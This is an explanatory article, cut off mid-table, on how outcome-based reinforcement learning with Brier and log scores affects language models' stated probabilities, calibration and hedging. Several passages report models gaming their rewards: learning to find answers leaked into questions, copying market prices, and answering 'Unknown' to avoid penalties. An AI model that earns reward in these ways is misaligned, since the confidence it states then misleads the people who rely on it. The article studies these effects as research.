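# How training on forecasting outcomes changes a language model's stated confidence and hedging

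## How a forecast becomes a training reward

A language model is a program that produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of text and then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a formula or a judge gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The method became common in mathematics and programming, where a checker can immediately mark an answer right or wrong. Since 2025, several research groups have applied it to forecasting. The model reads a question about a real event, reasons in writing and states a probability, and the reward comes from a score that compares the probability with what happened.

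Training a language model by scoring its forecasts against outcomes could make its stated confidence and hedging more or less honest, which affects how far readers can trust them. Stated confidence is the probability the model writes in its answer, as distinct from the probabilities it computes for its next token and whatever its internal activations encode. Hedging means expressing doubt, either through a probability well away from 0 and 1 or through words such as "probably", and it is warranted when it matches the real uncertainty. Most of the published experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

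### One question, from the news to the update

In one example from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), the model must predict, as of December 3, 2025, whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire agreement before March 1, 2026. It receives the resolution criteria (a written agreement counts, but an informal understanding or a one-sided pause does not) and summaries of ten news articles, the latest from December 2. In one article, a US official says that Ukraine has agreed to a deal with only minor details left, while in another, Russia rules out major concessions. The model's instructions are to take reported facts as true, weigh other people's predictions as evidence, and express more uncertainty where the context provides little information. It then reasons about the question and gives a probability between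 0 and 1.

The event has already resolved by the time of training, but the model must still forecast it because it sees nothing published after the prediction date. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same firm, Lightning Rod Labs, also used only events that resolved after the end of the model's own training data, so the model could not have already learned the answers. A separate, frozen language model read the later news and recorded each outcome as Yes or No without seeing the forecasts. Its mistakes add noise to the recorded outcomes, but the forecasting model cannot influence them.

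The model answers each question several times. Each response, including its reasoning and forecast, is called a rollout. The ceasefire study sampled eight rollouts per question, and *Future-as-Label* sampled four. The rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so one may forecast 0.05 and another 0.45. The training program scores each rollout against the outcome, compares the scores for the same question, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

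In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) paired 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket with earlier headlines. They showed the model each question once, in chronological order. They report that a second pass leads to severe over-fitting, since the model in effect learns the outcomes it is supposed to forecast.

### Two scores, and why honesty is optimal

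Let the outcome y be 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and let q be the stated probability. The Brier score is the squared difference, (q − y)². Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score. A forecast of 0.10 scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while a forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 either way.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so it is log q after a Yes and log(1 − q) after a No. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. Confident errors affect the two scores very differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier loss is 0.980, and after a forecast of 0.1% it is 0.998, which is only slightly worse. The log score falls from about −4.6 to about −6.9 between the same two forecasts and has no lower limit as q approaches 0. Turtel and colleagues therefore clip all probabilities to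 between 0.001 and 0.999 in the ceasefire study.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the true probability of Yes. Then

Expected Brier loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no choice of q can reduce. The second is the price of stating something other than p, and it vanishes only at q = p. Rounding towards certainty therefore costs something on average, and so does retreating to the middle. With p = 0.10, a stated 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the expected loss, and a stated 0.50 adds 0.16. (For the log score, setting the derivative of p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) to zero gives q = p again.)

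*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the "true probability" of a one-time event, such as a ceasefire, as the best possible forecast from everything published by a certain date. Its model searches for its own evidence, so the paper also defines a second target, the best possible forecast from the articles the model actually found. The model's total shortfall then splits into an information gap and a reporting gap. A model can lower its Brier score by reading better or by turning what it has read into a better number, and only the latter changes how honestly it states its confidence. When the model is given the news, as in the ceasefire study, it doesn't have to search for evidence, but it may still read the same ten summaries well or badly.

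### Calibration and discrimination

Nobody can observe p for a single question, so evaluators assess many forecasts together. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of all events forecast at 0.7 should happen. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, and that about 30% of such events should fail to happen. A single miss is therefore not evidence of poor calibration.

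The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency of Yes in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Discrimination is a separate quality that describes how well the forecasts rank events that happen above events that do not. It is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen Yes event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen No event, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

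In this example, three forecasters each answer the same ten invented questions, three of which resolve Yes. The base rate, the share of Yes outcomes, is 30%, close to the 27.0% in the ceasefire study's training set.

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | No | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | No | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | No | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
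| 5 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 6 | No | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 7 | No | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 8 | No | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 9 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Mean Brier score | | 0.225 | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| ECE | | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Ana can tell the likelier events from the less likely ones, but the events she puts at 0.10 happen with frequency 0.20, and those she puts at 0.60 happen with frequency 0.40. Her ECE is the average of those two gaps, 0.15. Ben forecasts the base rate of 0.30 every time, so all his forecasts fall into one bin, where the observed frequency is also 0.30, and his ECE is zero. He has no discrimination, so his forecasts can't help anyone decide which of the ten events to prepare for, yet his Brier score is better than Ana's. Cleo ranks the questions as Ana does but corrects the probabilities, and her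 Brier score is better than both of theirs.

So a fall in ECE, or even in the Brier score, does not by itself show that a model has learned anything about particular events. Ben's column shows why discrimination should be reported alongside calibration. ECE also depends on how the forecasts are binned. The ceasefire study uses ten bins of equal width, while the Polymarket study by Turtel and colleagues uses ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts, so their ECE figures are not strictly comparable. In addition, errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out.

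### Comparing rollouts on the same question

The scores so far grade a forecast. To change a model, the training algorithm has to turn grades into updates, and most work on forecasting uses some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate how much reward a question would normally bring. GRPO takes that estimate from the group of rollouts itself. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward:

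Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G,

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and G is the number of rollouts. A positive advantage makes the rollout's text more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets how strongly. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step that most forecasting studies drop because it can push forecasts towards 0 and 1.) Subtracting the average does no harm to the incentive for honesty. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that the expected advantage stays proportional to the true one, with a factor of (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 for eight rollouts.

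This procedure can only change how often the model writes responses it already sometimes writes. It never gives the model the right probability to copy. If all rollouts on the ceasefire question end at the same number, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose instead that four rollouts end with forecasts of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, and that the true probability, given the news, is 0.10. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the advantages are as follows.

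| Stated probability | Advantage after No | Advantage after Yes | Average, if p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.061 | −0.239 | +0.031 |
| 0.10 | +0.054 | −0.146 | +0.034 |
| 0.20 | +0.024 | +0.024 | +0.024 |
| 0.45 | −0.139 | +0.361 | −0.089 |

The correct forecast, 0.10, ranks first in the last column, as the proof requires, but not in the other two. After a No, which happens nine times in ten, training reinforces the overconfident 0.05 rollout most. After a Yes, it reinforces the 0.45 rollout most and makes the correct one less likely. The correct forecast comes out ahead only on average over many questions, because the rare Yes lowers the reward of the 0.05 rollout much more than that of the 0.10 rollout.

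### Why one outcome is a noisy label

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) uses a die roll as an example. The correct forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but the label is either 0 or 1. If the die lands on six, training rewards a forecast of 1.0 the most and may penalise 1/6. The correct forecast never earns the maximum reward, whichever number comes up.

In the table, the rollout at 0.10 beats the one at 0.05 by 0.0025 on average, but on any single question it loses by 0.0075 or wins by 0.0925. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.03, twelve times the average. It would take about 144 such questions for the standard error to fall to the size of the average difference. The noise would be much larger without the comparison inside a group, because the Brier loss of the 0.10 forecast alone is either 0.01 or 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.24. All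 rollouts on a question share one outcome, so the subtraction within a group removes luck that affects them equally, but not luck that favours one forecast over another. Turtel and colleagues give the removal of shared luck as their reason for using GRPO in *Future-as-Label*.

Levy also measured how much random labels harm training. He took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a small model (Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters) in three ways. In the regular condition, the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct one. In the randomised condition, he treated the correct answer as a percentage and drew the label at random, so a problem with the answer 40 had a 40% chance of getting the label 100 and otherwise got 0. The third condition rewarded only the correct format. The model solved about 75% of the problems after regular training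 and about 67.5% after training with the format reward alone. The randomised runs averaged about 65% after 512 examples, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs.

Levy concludes that the noise was harmful in most cases. One standard deviation is weak evidence of harm, but the model did learn a good deal from 512 exact labels and nothing measurable from 512 random ones. When he trained models on resolved questions from forecasting platforms, they ended up answering 50% to everything. He got better results using Polymarket prices as labels, since a price is already a probability. In a note of October 2026, he adds that he had not removed the division by the standard deviation, which he believes weakens his results on outcome labels. His runs were also small. They show that learning from outcomes is slow, but larger experiments are needed to determine whether several thousand questions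 are enough. Market prices also have a drawback, which Xu and colleagues describe as trading variance for bias, because a price can carry the traders' herding and errors into the label.

The noise affects the model's reasoning as well as its stated probability. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) object to yes/no questions because wrong reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time, and training then reinforces it. The problem is arguably greater when only 27% of questions resolve Yes, since any argument for a low probability will look good on most questions. They instead ask for a name or a place as a short free-text answer and score it with an adapted Brier rule that gives 0 for zero confidence.

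### The number, the words and the silence

The reward in the ceasefire study depends only on the final probability and the outcome, but the training update affects the whole response. *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token of an output, and the forecasting studies kept that feature. Training can therefore change the rest of the response as well as the final probability.

The score directly shapes the number a model gives, and it also affects the wording around that number. Training makes a phrase such as "it is hard to say" more or less likely depending on the score of the forecast that followed it, without checking whether the phrase was apt. The wording and the number can then contradict each other. Turtel and colleagues quote a response from the Polymarket study that reads "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", which expresses doubt in words but gives a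 probability that allows for none. In another of their runs, some responses mixed Chinese with English or broke into fragments. They then deducted reward for gibberish, out-of-place passages in other languages and missing explanations.

Finally, training can change how often a model gives a forecast. A non-answer is a refusal, an "Unknown", or an output from which no probability can be read, and the designers of the training have to decide what reward it gets. In the ceasefire study, Turtel and colleagues set the reward for an invalid output at −1 under the Brier rule, equal to the worst possible forecast, and at −8 under the log rule, where the worst valid forecast gets about −6.9. Under each of the study's five scoring rules, at most 0.27% of responses to the test questions lacked a forecast. In the Polymarket study, a non-answer also received the maximum loss of 1 during training, but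 in evaluation it received only 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

If a developer trained with that lower penalty, an overconfident forecaster could reduce its expected loss by staying silent. A forecaster that states true probabilities never gains from silence on average, because its expected loss, p(1 − p), never exceeds 0.25. But one that says 0.95 about events that happen 60% of the time has an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.1225, or about 0.36, which is more than the penalty for silence. It could reduce its loss further by stating 0.60, but it would first have to learn to do so.

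Researchers and critics disagree about what such training will do. Some expect calibration to improve, because a reward that favours honest probabilities will teach the model to state them. Others expect the noise of single outcomes and the details of the algorithm to push forecasts towards 0 and 1, even when the evidence leaves doubt.

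## The view that training on outcomes improves calibration

The argument for this view starts from a weakness in the rewards used for mathematics and programming, which normally depend only on whether the answer is right. These rewards penalize a confident error no more than a cautious wrong guess, so training can raise accuracy while worsening calibration, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out. A proper scoring rule should prevent this because it rewards honest probabilities and penalizes confident errors more than cautious ones.

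Supporters also consider outcomes more reliable than the preferences of human raters or other language models, which developers often use for training. A rater may prefer an answer because it sounds assured or agreeable, and a model can learn to adopt that tone, but the wording of a forecast can't change whether Russia and Ukraine sign a ceasefire. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues argue that a model judge that rereads the same information as the forecaster can pass on its own biases, whereas news published after the forecast provides new evidence. Outcomes also need no human labelling, so a developer can collect many thousands of them.

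### The Polymarket study and *Future-as-Label*

For the 2025 Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that was already trained on a larger model's examples of written reasoning. They trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions, then ran a second set of experiments that added 100,000 questions generated by Lightning Rod Labs' software. All 1,265 test questions had prediction dates after the last training question had resolved. The researchers also used OpenAI's o3 model to flag any test question whose news articles contained information from after the prediction date, and they dropped those questions.

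Before training, the model had an ECE of 0.089 and a Brier score of 0.215 on the test. After training on the larger set with a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, it had an ECE of 0.054 and a Brier score of 0.192. Training instead with ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from each reward, gave an ECE of 0.062 and a Brier score of 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, had an ECE of 0.093, and Polymarket's prices had an ECE of 0.043.

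The ReMax figures combine seven forecasts for each question. Pooling alone could improve calibration, because it pulls stray extreme forecasts towards the middle. But a ReMax model trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions already had an ECE of 0.067 without pooling, so most of the gain doesn't seem to depend on pooling. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled model's ECE runs from 0.041 to 0.082, and its upper end is just below the untrained model's 0.089. The interval includes the results for modified GRPO and for the market, so the study doesn't establish a ranking of the three. Turtel and colleagues report significance tests that show clear improvements in Brier score, but they report none for ECE.

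They also simulated a one-share bet on every test question, buying when the model's forecast was above the market price and selling when it was below. Each of the two trained models made just over $50 on stakes of about $430, compared with $39 for o1. Almost all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions that the market put between 40% and 60%. The trained forecasts therefore contained some information that the prices lacked, though the untrained model also made a profit.

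*Future-as-Label* reports larger changes. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 generated questions with the log score as the reward. The training forecasts were dated January 30, 2025 or earlier, and the test forecasts February 1 or later. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, ECE fell from 0.2175 to 0.1042 and the Brier score from 0.2472 to 0.1793. On 500 generated questions, ECE fell from 0.1732 to 0.0598 and the Brier score from 0.2432 to 0.1979. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large and did not have the forecasting training, had an ECE of 0.1905 on the Metaculus questions and 0.1695 on the generated ones.

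This study also pooled forecasts from the untrained model, taking the median of seven per question. Pooling did not reproduce the effect of training. ECE was 0.2289 on the Metaculus questions and 0.1864 on the generated ones, slightly worse than with a single forecast.

The untrained model was a weak baseline. A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, and the model scored only slightly better than that on both tests. A model that starts so badly can improve a lot by correcting a crude general error, such as overestimating how many events will happen. Still, the firm's later work also found improvement. In the ceasefire study, Turtel and colleagues tried five scoring rules as rewards, and all five trained models had a lower Brier score and a lower ECE than the untrained model on 965 held-out questions.

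Levy has doubts about learning from single outcomes, and attributes the weak results of other researchers' attempts at the time mainly to their use of outcomes as labels. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Polymarket prices instead, and it outperformed the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. But he measured performance by closeness to market prices, which his model had trained on and Claude had not, so the comparison doesn't show which labels produce better forecasts of events. *Future-as-Label* shows that a model larger than Levy's can learn a good deal from about five thousand single outcomes.

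### Open-ended questions from the news

Chandak and colleagues trained a smaller model, OpenForecaster8B, on many more questions. They started with Qwen3-8B and trained it on 52,183 questions with short free-text answers and about 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. One of their sample questions asks who will become prime minister of Ukraine by July 17, 2025.

The researchers had a language model write free-text questions from about 248,000 articles by five news outlets, with up to three questions per article. A second model rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer. Even then, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their own text, and the researchers had to rewrite or discard them. When they trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions instead, the model became a worse forecaster, perhaps because it had learned to look for leaked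 answers. *Curating the Future*, the version of the work published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also reports this drop. Even when the reward depends on outcomes rather than human approval, a badly written question lets a model earn it without forecasting.

For the free-text questions, the reward is the adapted Brier score plus one point for a correct answer. The extra point may look like a return to rewarding accuracy alone, but it leaves the incentive for honest confidence intact. If the answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is

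p + p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p + 2pq − q²

= p + p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model still does best by stating its honest confidence. The other two terms grow with p, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct.

Chandak and colleagues compared this combined reward with two alternatives on a validation set of 207 questions. Rewarding accuracy alone drove the adapted Brier score below zero, which is worse than stating zero confidence every time. Rewarding the Brier score alone improved both accuracy and the score, but the model answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. The combined reward gave the best accuracy and matched the Brier score from rewarding that score alone. The models practised on the same questions and differed only in the reward, so the comparison is good evidence that the scoring rule matters, not just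 the practice.

The final test used 302 questions from five other news outlets, covering May to August 2025. The model could read excerpts from articles published up to a month before each question resolved. Its Brier score was better than that of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, and it was more accurate than Qwen3-235B. On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside forecasting benchmark, it had the highest accuracy of the models compared. On 449 Metaculus questions it beat several larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but gpt-oss-120b did significantly better. Chandak and colleagues show that calibration improved on their own test by plotting a curve that moves closer to the diagonal, but they don't give an ECE figure for it.

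The benefit also depended on the format of the questions. In a separate experiment, training on 20,000 free-text questions raised the adapted Brier score on the validation set from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on 20,000 yes/no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on free-text questions alone did not improve the yes/no forecasts on Metaculus. A model may therefore learn to state its confidence well in one format of forecasting question but not another.

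A last check tested whether the model's forecasts were consistent with one another. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. According to the paper's text, training made forecasts 44% more consistent on one measure and 19% on another, but its table of results gives 15% and 4%. On the check for opposites, inconsistency grew by 46% and 37%. This weakens the case that training teaches honest confidence, because a model that states its confidence honestly should give matching probabilities when the question is reversed.

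### Learning from tomorrow's news

All the training questions so far concerned past events, so the researchers relied on dates and filters to hide the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the risk of leaked outcomes by training on events that had not yet happened. At 8 p.m. each day, the system collected 500 yes/no questions due to resolve the next day. Three open models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, searched the web at least once per question and stated a probability, and the system stored four rollouts for each question. At 8:30 the next evening, it looked up the outcomes, computed the negative Brier scores and updated the models.

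After eight days of training, Han and colleagues tested the original version of each model and the eight daily versions that followed on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose over the days, while the Brier score and ECE fell. They show the ECE values only in a plot, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other studies. Each model also scored higher after training on a separate benchmark of up to 50 questions a day, which included multiple-choice and numerical questions.

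Under the daily schedule, the system discarded an average of 35.65% of the questions over five days of observation because their outcomes weren't available at the appointed time. That left about 320 usable questions a day, all with a one-day horizon. The models could also reach prediction markets through their searches. A model that learns to find and copy a market price will become better calibrated without getting better at judging evidence. Han and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work.

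In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) gave several models the market price. All the forecasts moved towards it, and none reliably beat it. For their main experiment they therefore hid prices and blocked prediction-market sites. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model searched the web during training, and filters removed anything published after the forecast date.

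On 265 held-out questions, ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128 after training. It also fell in two variants, from 0.099 to 0.065 with the market price visible and from 0.170 to 0.103 without search. The main comparison does not cover quite the same cases for both models, because ECE includes only the forecasts a model gave, and the untrained model gave one in only 79% of cases while the trained model did so in nearly all.

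Afifi and colleagues' training made their model's stated confidence more accurate on average, but its forecasts still had a slightly worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 50%. The researchers report a score of 0.254, better than every frontier model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. With the version of the score they used, always answering 50% would get 0.25. The questions were hard, since they kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the crowd still scored 0.189.

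### Runs on larger models

The largest gain in Brier score for a model of more than 100 billion parameters comes from *AlphaBet*. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, to search for evidence and forecast the same events on several dates. Many of their questions have more than two possible answers, so they add up the squared errors over all the answers, which gives a score from 0 (best) to 2. Training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 held-out events and from 0.612 to 0.528 on 343 FutureX questions.

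They then tested where the improvement came from. They gave the articles found before and after training to the untrained and trained models, neither of which could search. When both models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Replacing the articles found before training with those found after it improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Most of the gain therefore came from turning the evidence into better probabilities, as supporters of outcome training would predict. But the trained model also scored 0.035 better when neither model saw any articles, so some of the gain may reflect a change in its default forecasts rather than a better reading of the news.

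Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with the Brier score as the reward. On a Metaculus scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. The scale is logarithmic, so this gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 65% to about 69%. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7. The post includes no measure of calibration, so the gain could come from better discrimination, better calibration or both.

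Thinking Machines has also published *Forecasting with RL*, a smaller run that anyone can repeat on Tinker, the training service the company sells. The recipe trains a model on 1,024 prediction-market questions and tests it on 256 later ones. The reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. On the test questions, always answering 50% scores 0.7500, and always answering the training set's base rate scores 0.7709.

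| Updates | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7998 | 0.7952 |
| 32 | 0.8207 | 0.8224 |
| 48 | 0.8222 | 0.8058 |
| 64 | 0.8262 | 0.8413 |
| 96 | 0.8071 | 0.8309 |
| 128 | 0.8294 | 0.8475 |

Both models ended well above where they started and above both constant forecasts. However, Qwen3.8-27B lost about 72% of its gain between updates 64 and 96 before recovering, so the measured effect depends heavily on when training stops. The recipe uses each training question twice, and Chandak and colleagues used theirs five times. Neither reports the severe over-fitting that led Turtel and colleagues to show each question only once in the Polymarket study. Qwen3.8-27B may also have seen some of the outcomes before this training. According to the recipe, the model reportedly gives early 2025 as the end of its training data, but its developer has not confirmed this, and the data may run later.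 As with Mantic's run, the recipe gives no ECE.

All these experiments used open models, which outsiders can train. In a March 2026 post for Thinking Machines, Mantic wrote that, to its knowledge, the commercial models that win forecasting tournaments, such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5, had not been explicitly trained to forecast. If so, the published gains may not carry over to those models, which forecast better to begin with.

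### Test sizes, interests and replication

The ECE figures come from fairly small tests, so they are less precise than they look. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an ECE above zero on a finite test, because the share of events that happen in each bin varies by chance. If its forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over ten bins with n questions in each, its expected ECE is roughly 0.32/√n. The last column of the table gives this value for each test.

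| Test | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | Expected ECE with perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket, modified GRPO | 1,265 | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.03 |
| Turtel and colleagues, Metaculus | 293 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.06 |
| Turtel and colleagues, generated questions | 500 | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.05 |
| Afifi and colleagues, prices hidden | 265 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.06 |

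The last column is only a rough guide, because real forecasts cluster and several questions may depend on the same event. It suggests that the model in *Future-as-Label* came close to the best measurable calibration on the generated questions, which resembled its training data, but was further from it on questions written by people. The two falls in that study are large compared with chance variation. The fall in the Polymarket study is smaller, and the larger test only partly makes up for that.

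Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in the result. Three of the Polymarket study's five authors and all four *Future-as-Label* authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers the software that generated the studies' questions. Afifi and colleagues work at Future Principle and received computing credits from the company whose training service they used. All the ECE figures in the table come from these two groups. OpenForecaster and *FutureWorld*, which come from academic teams, also found better calibration but published it as curves rather than ECE figures. Outsiders can still check much of the commercial groups' work. Lightning Rod Labs has released the training data and trained model from *Future-as-Label*, and Afifi and colleagues have released their test environment and a record of every rollout.

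Independent replications are scarcer. The closest is in *AlphaBet*, where Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method to GLM-4.5-Air. The Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their own test, and the confidence intervals before and after training overlap in both cases. Ye and colleagues suggest that the method did poorly because it trains a model on articles it is given, while their test required the model to search. After training, the model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4. These results indicate that the benefit can shrink or vanish when the model has to find its own evidence, although the study is not a clean replication.

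The studies also don't show whether reinforcement learning is needed to improve calibration. A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and fit a simple formula to its past forecasts. If events the model rated at 0.9 had happened 70% of the time, for example, the formula would turn 0.9 into 0.7. Xu and colleagues call for a comparison between this kind of correction and training with a proper score, using the same model, data and computing budget. If the formula did as well on ECE, the argument for training would have to rest on better discrimination, or on the convenience of a model whose stated probabilities don't need correcting.

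## The view that training pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts most on average, but a training algorithm computes each update from only a few rollouts and can distort the rewards in the process. Most of the evidence that outcome training produces overconfident models concerns one such distortion, the division by the group's standard deviation in the original version of GRPO. Noise in single outcomes and rewards that ignore the stated confidence can also do harm, through different mechanisms.

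### How an honest score can favour overconfidence

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9, and two rollouts forecast 0.90 and 0.99. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| | Forecast 0.90 | Forecast 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after Yes | −0.0100 | −0.0001 |
| Reward after No | −0.8100 | −0.9801 |
| Average reward | −0.0900 | −0.0981 |
| Advantage after Yes, with the division | −1 | +1 |
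| Advantage after No, with the division | +1 | −1 |
| Average advantage, with the division | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The 0.99 rollout scores better nine times in ten, but only by 0.0099. One time in ten it scores worse by 0.1701, about 17 times as much. The honest forecast of 0.9 therefore scores better by 0.0081 on average, which is the square of the 0.09 by which 0.99 overstates the probability.

Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two, each reward lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the advantages become +1 and −1 however far apart the rewards were. The overconfident rollout, which forecasts 0.99, gets +1 nine times in ten and −1 the tenth time, for an average of +0.8. Its rare large loss counts no more than each of its frequent small gains, so training makes the 0.99 forecast more likely.

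With two rollouts, the advantage does not depend on the size of the error. The higher forecast gets +1 after a Yes and −1 after a No, so its average advantage is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive for any event that is more likely than not. If the true probability were 0.55, training would on average reinforce a forecast of 0.99 over one of 0.55.

Larger groups retain some information about the size of errors, but not always enough to favour the correct forecast. In the earlier ceasefire example, with forecasts of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, the correct forecast of 0.10 had the highest average advantage without the division. With the division, the overconfident forecast of 0.05 has a higher average advantage (+0.57) than the correct one (+0.53).

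The problem gets worse as a model's forecasts on a question become more alike. Let the forecasts in a group lie close to their mean m, with a standard deviation of s. Over such a short range, the reward is nearly a straight line, which rises with the forecast q after a Yes and falls after a No. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the steepness of the line, and the advantage becomes about (q − m)/s after a Yes and −(q − m)/s after a No. The average is

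p(q − m)/s − (1 − p)(q − m)/s = (2p − 1)(q − m)/s.

This formula does not depend on whether m is already too high. If p is above 0.5, training favours the higher forecasts in the group, and continues to do so after the mean has risen. Nothing in the formula stops the forecasts from rising until they reach 1. This applies to both the Brier score and the log score, because the division cancels the steepness of each. The log score's heavier penalty for confident errors therefore does not prevent the drift.

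Bereket and Leskovec describe this as a feedback loop. In their simulations, the divided advantages are close to the correct ones while a model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the forecasts gather around the true probability, the algorithm starts to give overconfident forecasts advantages that are too high, and this error grows as the model becomes more overconfident.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes no such reversal in mathematics, where GRPO began. A math problem has one right answer, so the same set of rollouts earns the same rewards every time, and dividing them all by one positive number can't change which did best. (The division does change how much weight each question gets, so Zichen Liu and colleagues removed it in Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant.) In forecasting, the standard deviation depends on how the event turns out. In the ceasefire example it is 0.081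 after a No and 0.229 after a Yes, so the division shrinks the training signal from the rarer Yes nearly three times as much as the signal from a No.

### Training with and without the division

In the cleanest test, Bereket and Leskovec removed only this division from the training. They generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of Yes answers, and trained a toy model that saw only the category and picked one of 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. The reward was the log score. With standard GRPO, the model ended up at 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 0.5 and at 0.99 for every category above it. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

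Answers this extreme should produce a figure close to 0.239. If the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those above one half average 0.75, which is 0.24 short of 0.99. Discrimination was also worse with the division (AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.82 without it), because a model that answers 0.99 for both a 55% category and a 95% category cannot rank them. Accuracy, which counts any forecast above 0.5 as a Yes, was 0.75 in both cases, so a developer who tracked only accuracy during training would not have noticed the problem.

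They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from a large genetics experiment. The model had to give the probability that disturbing a particular gene would strongly affect a particular cell trait.

| Algorithm | Divides by the standard deviation | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
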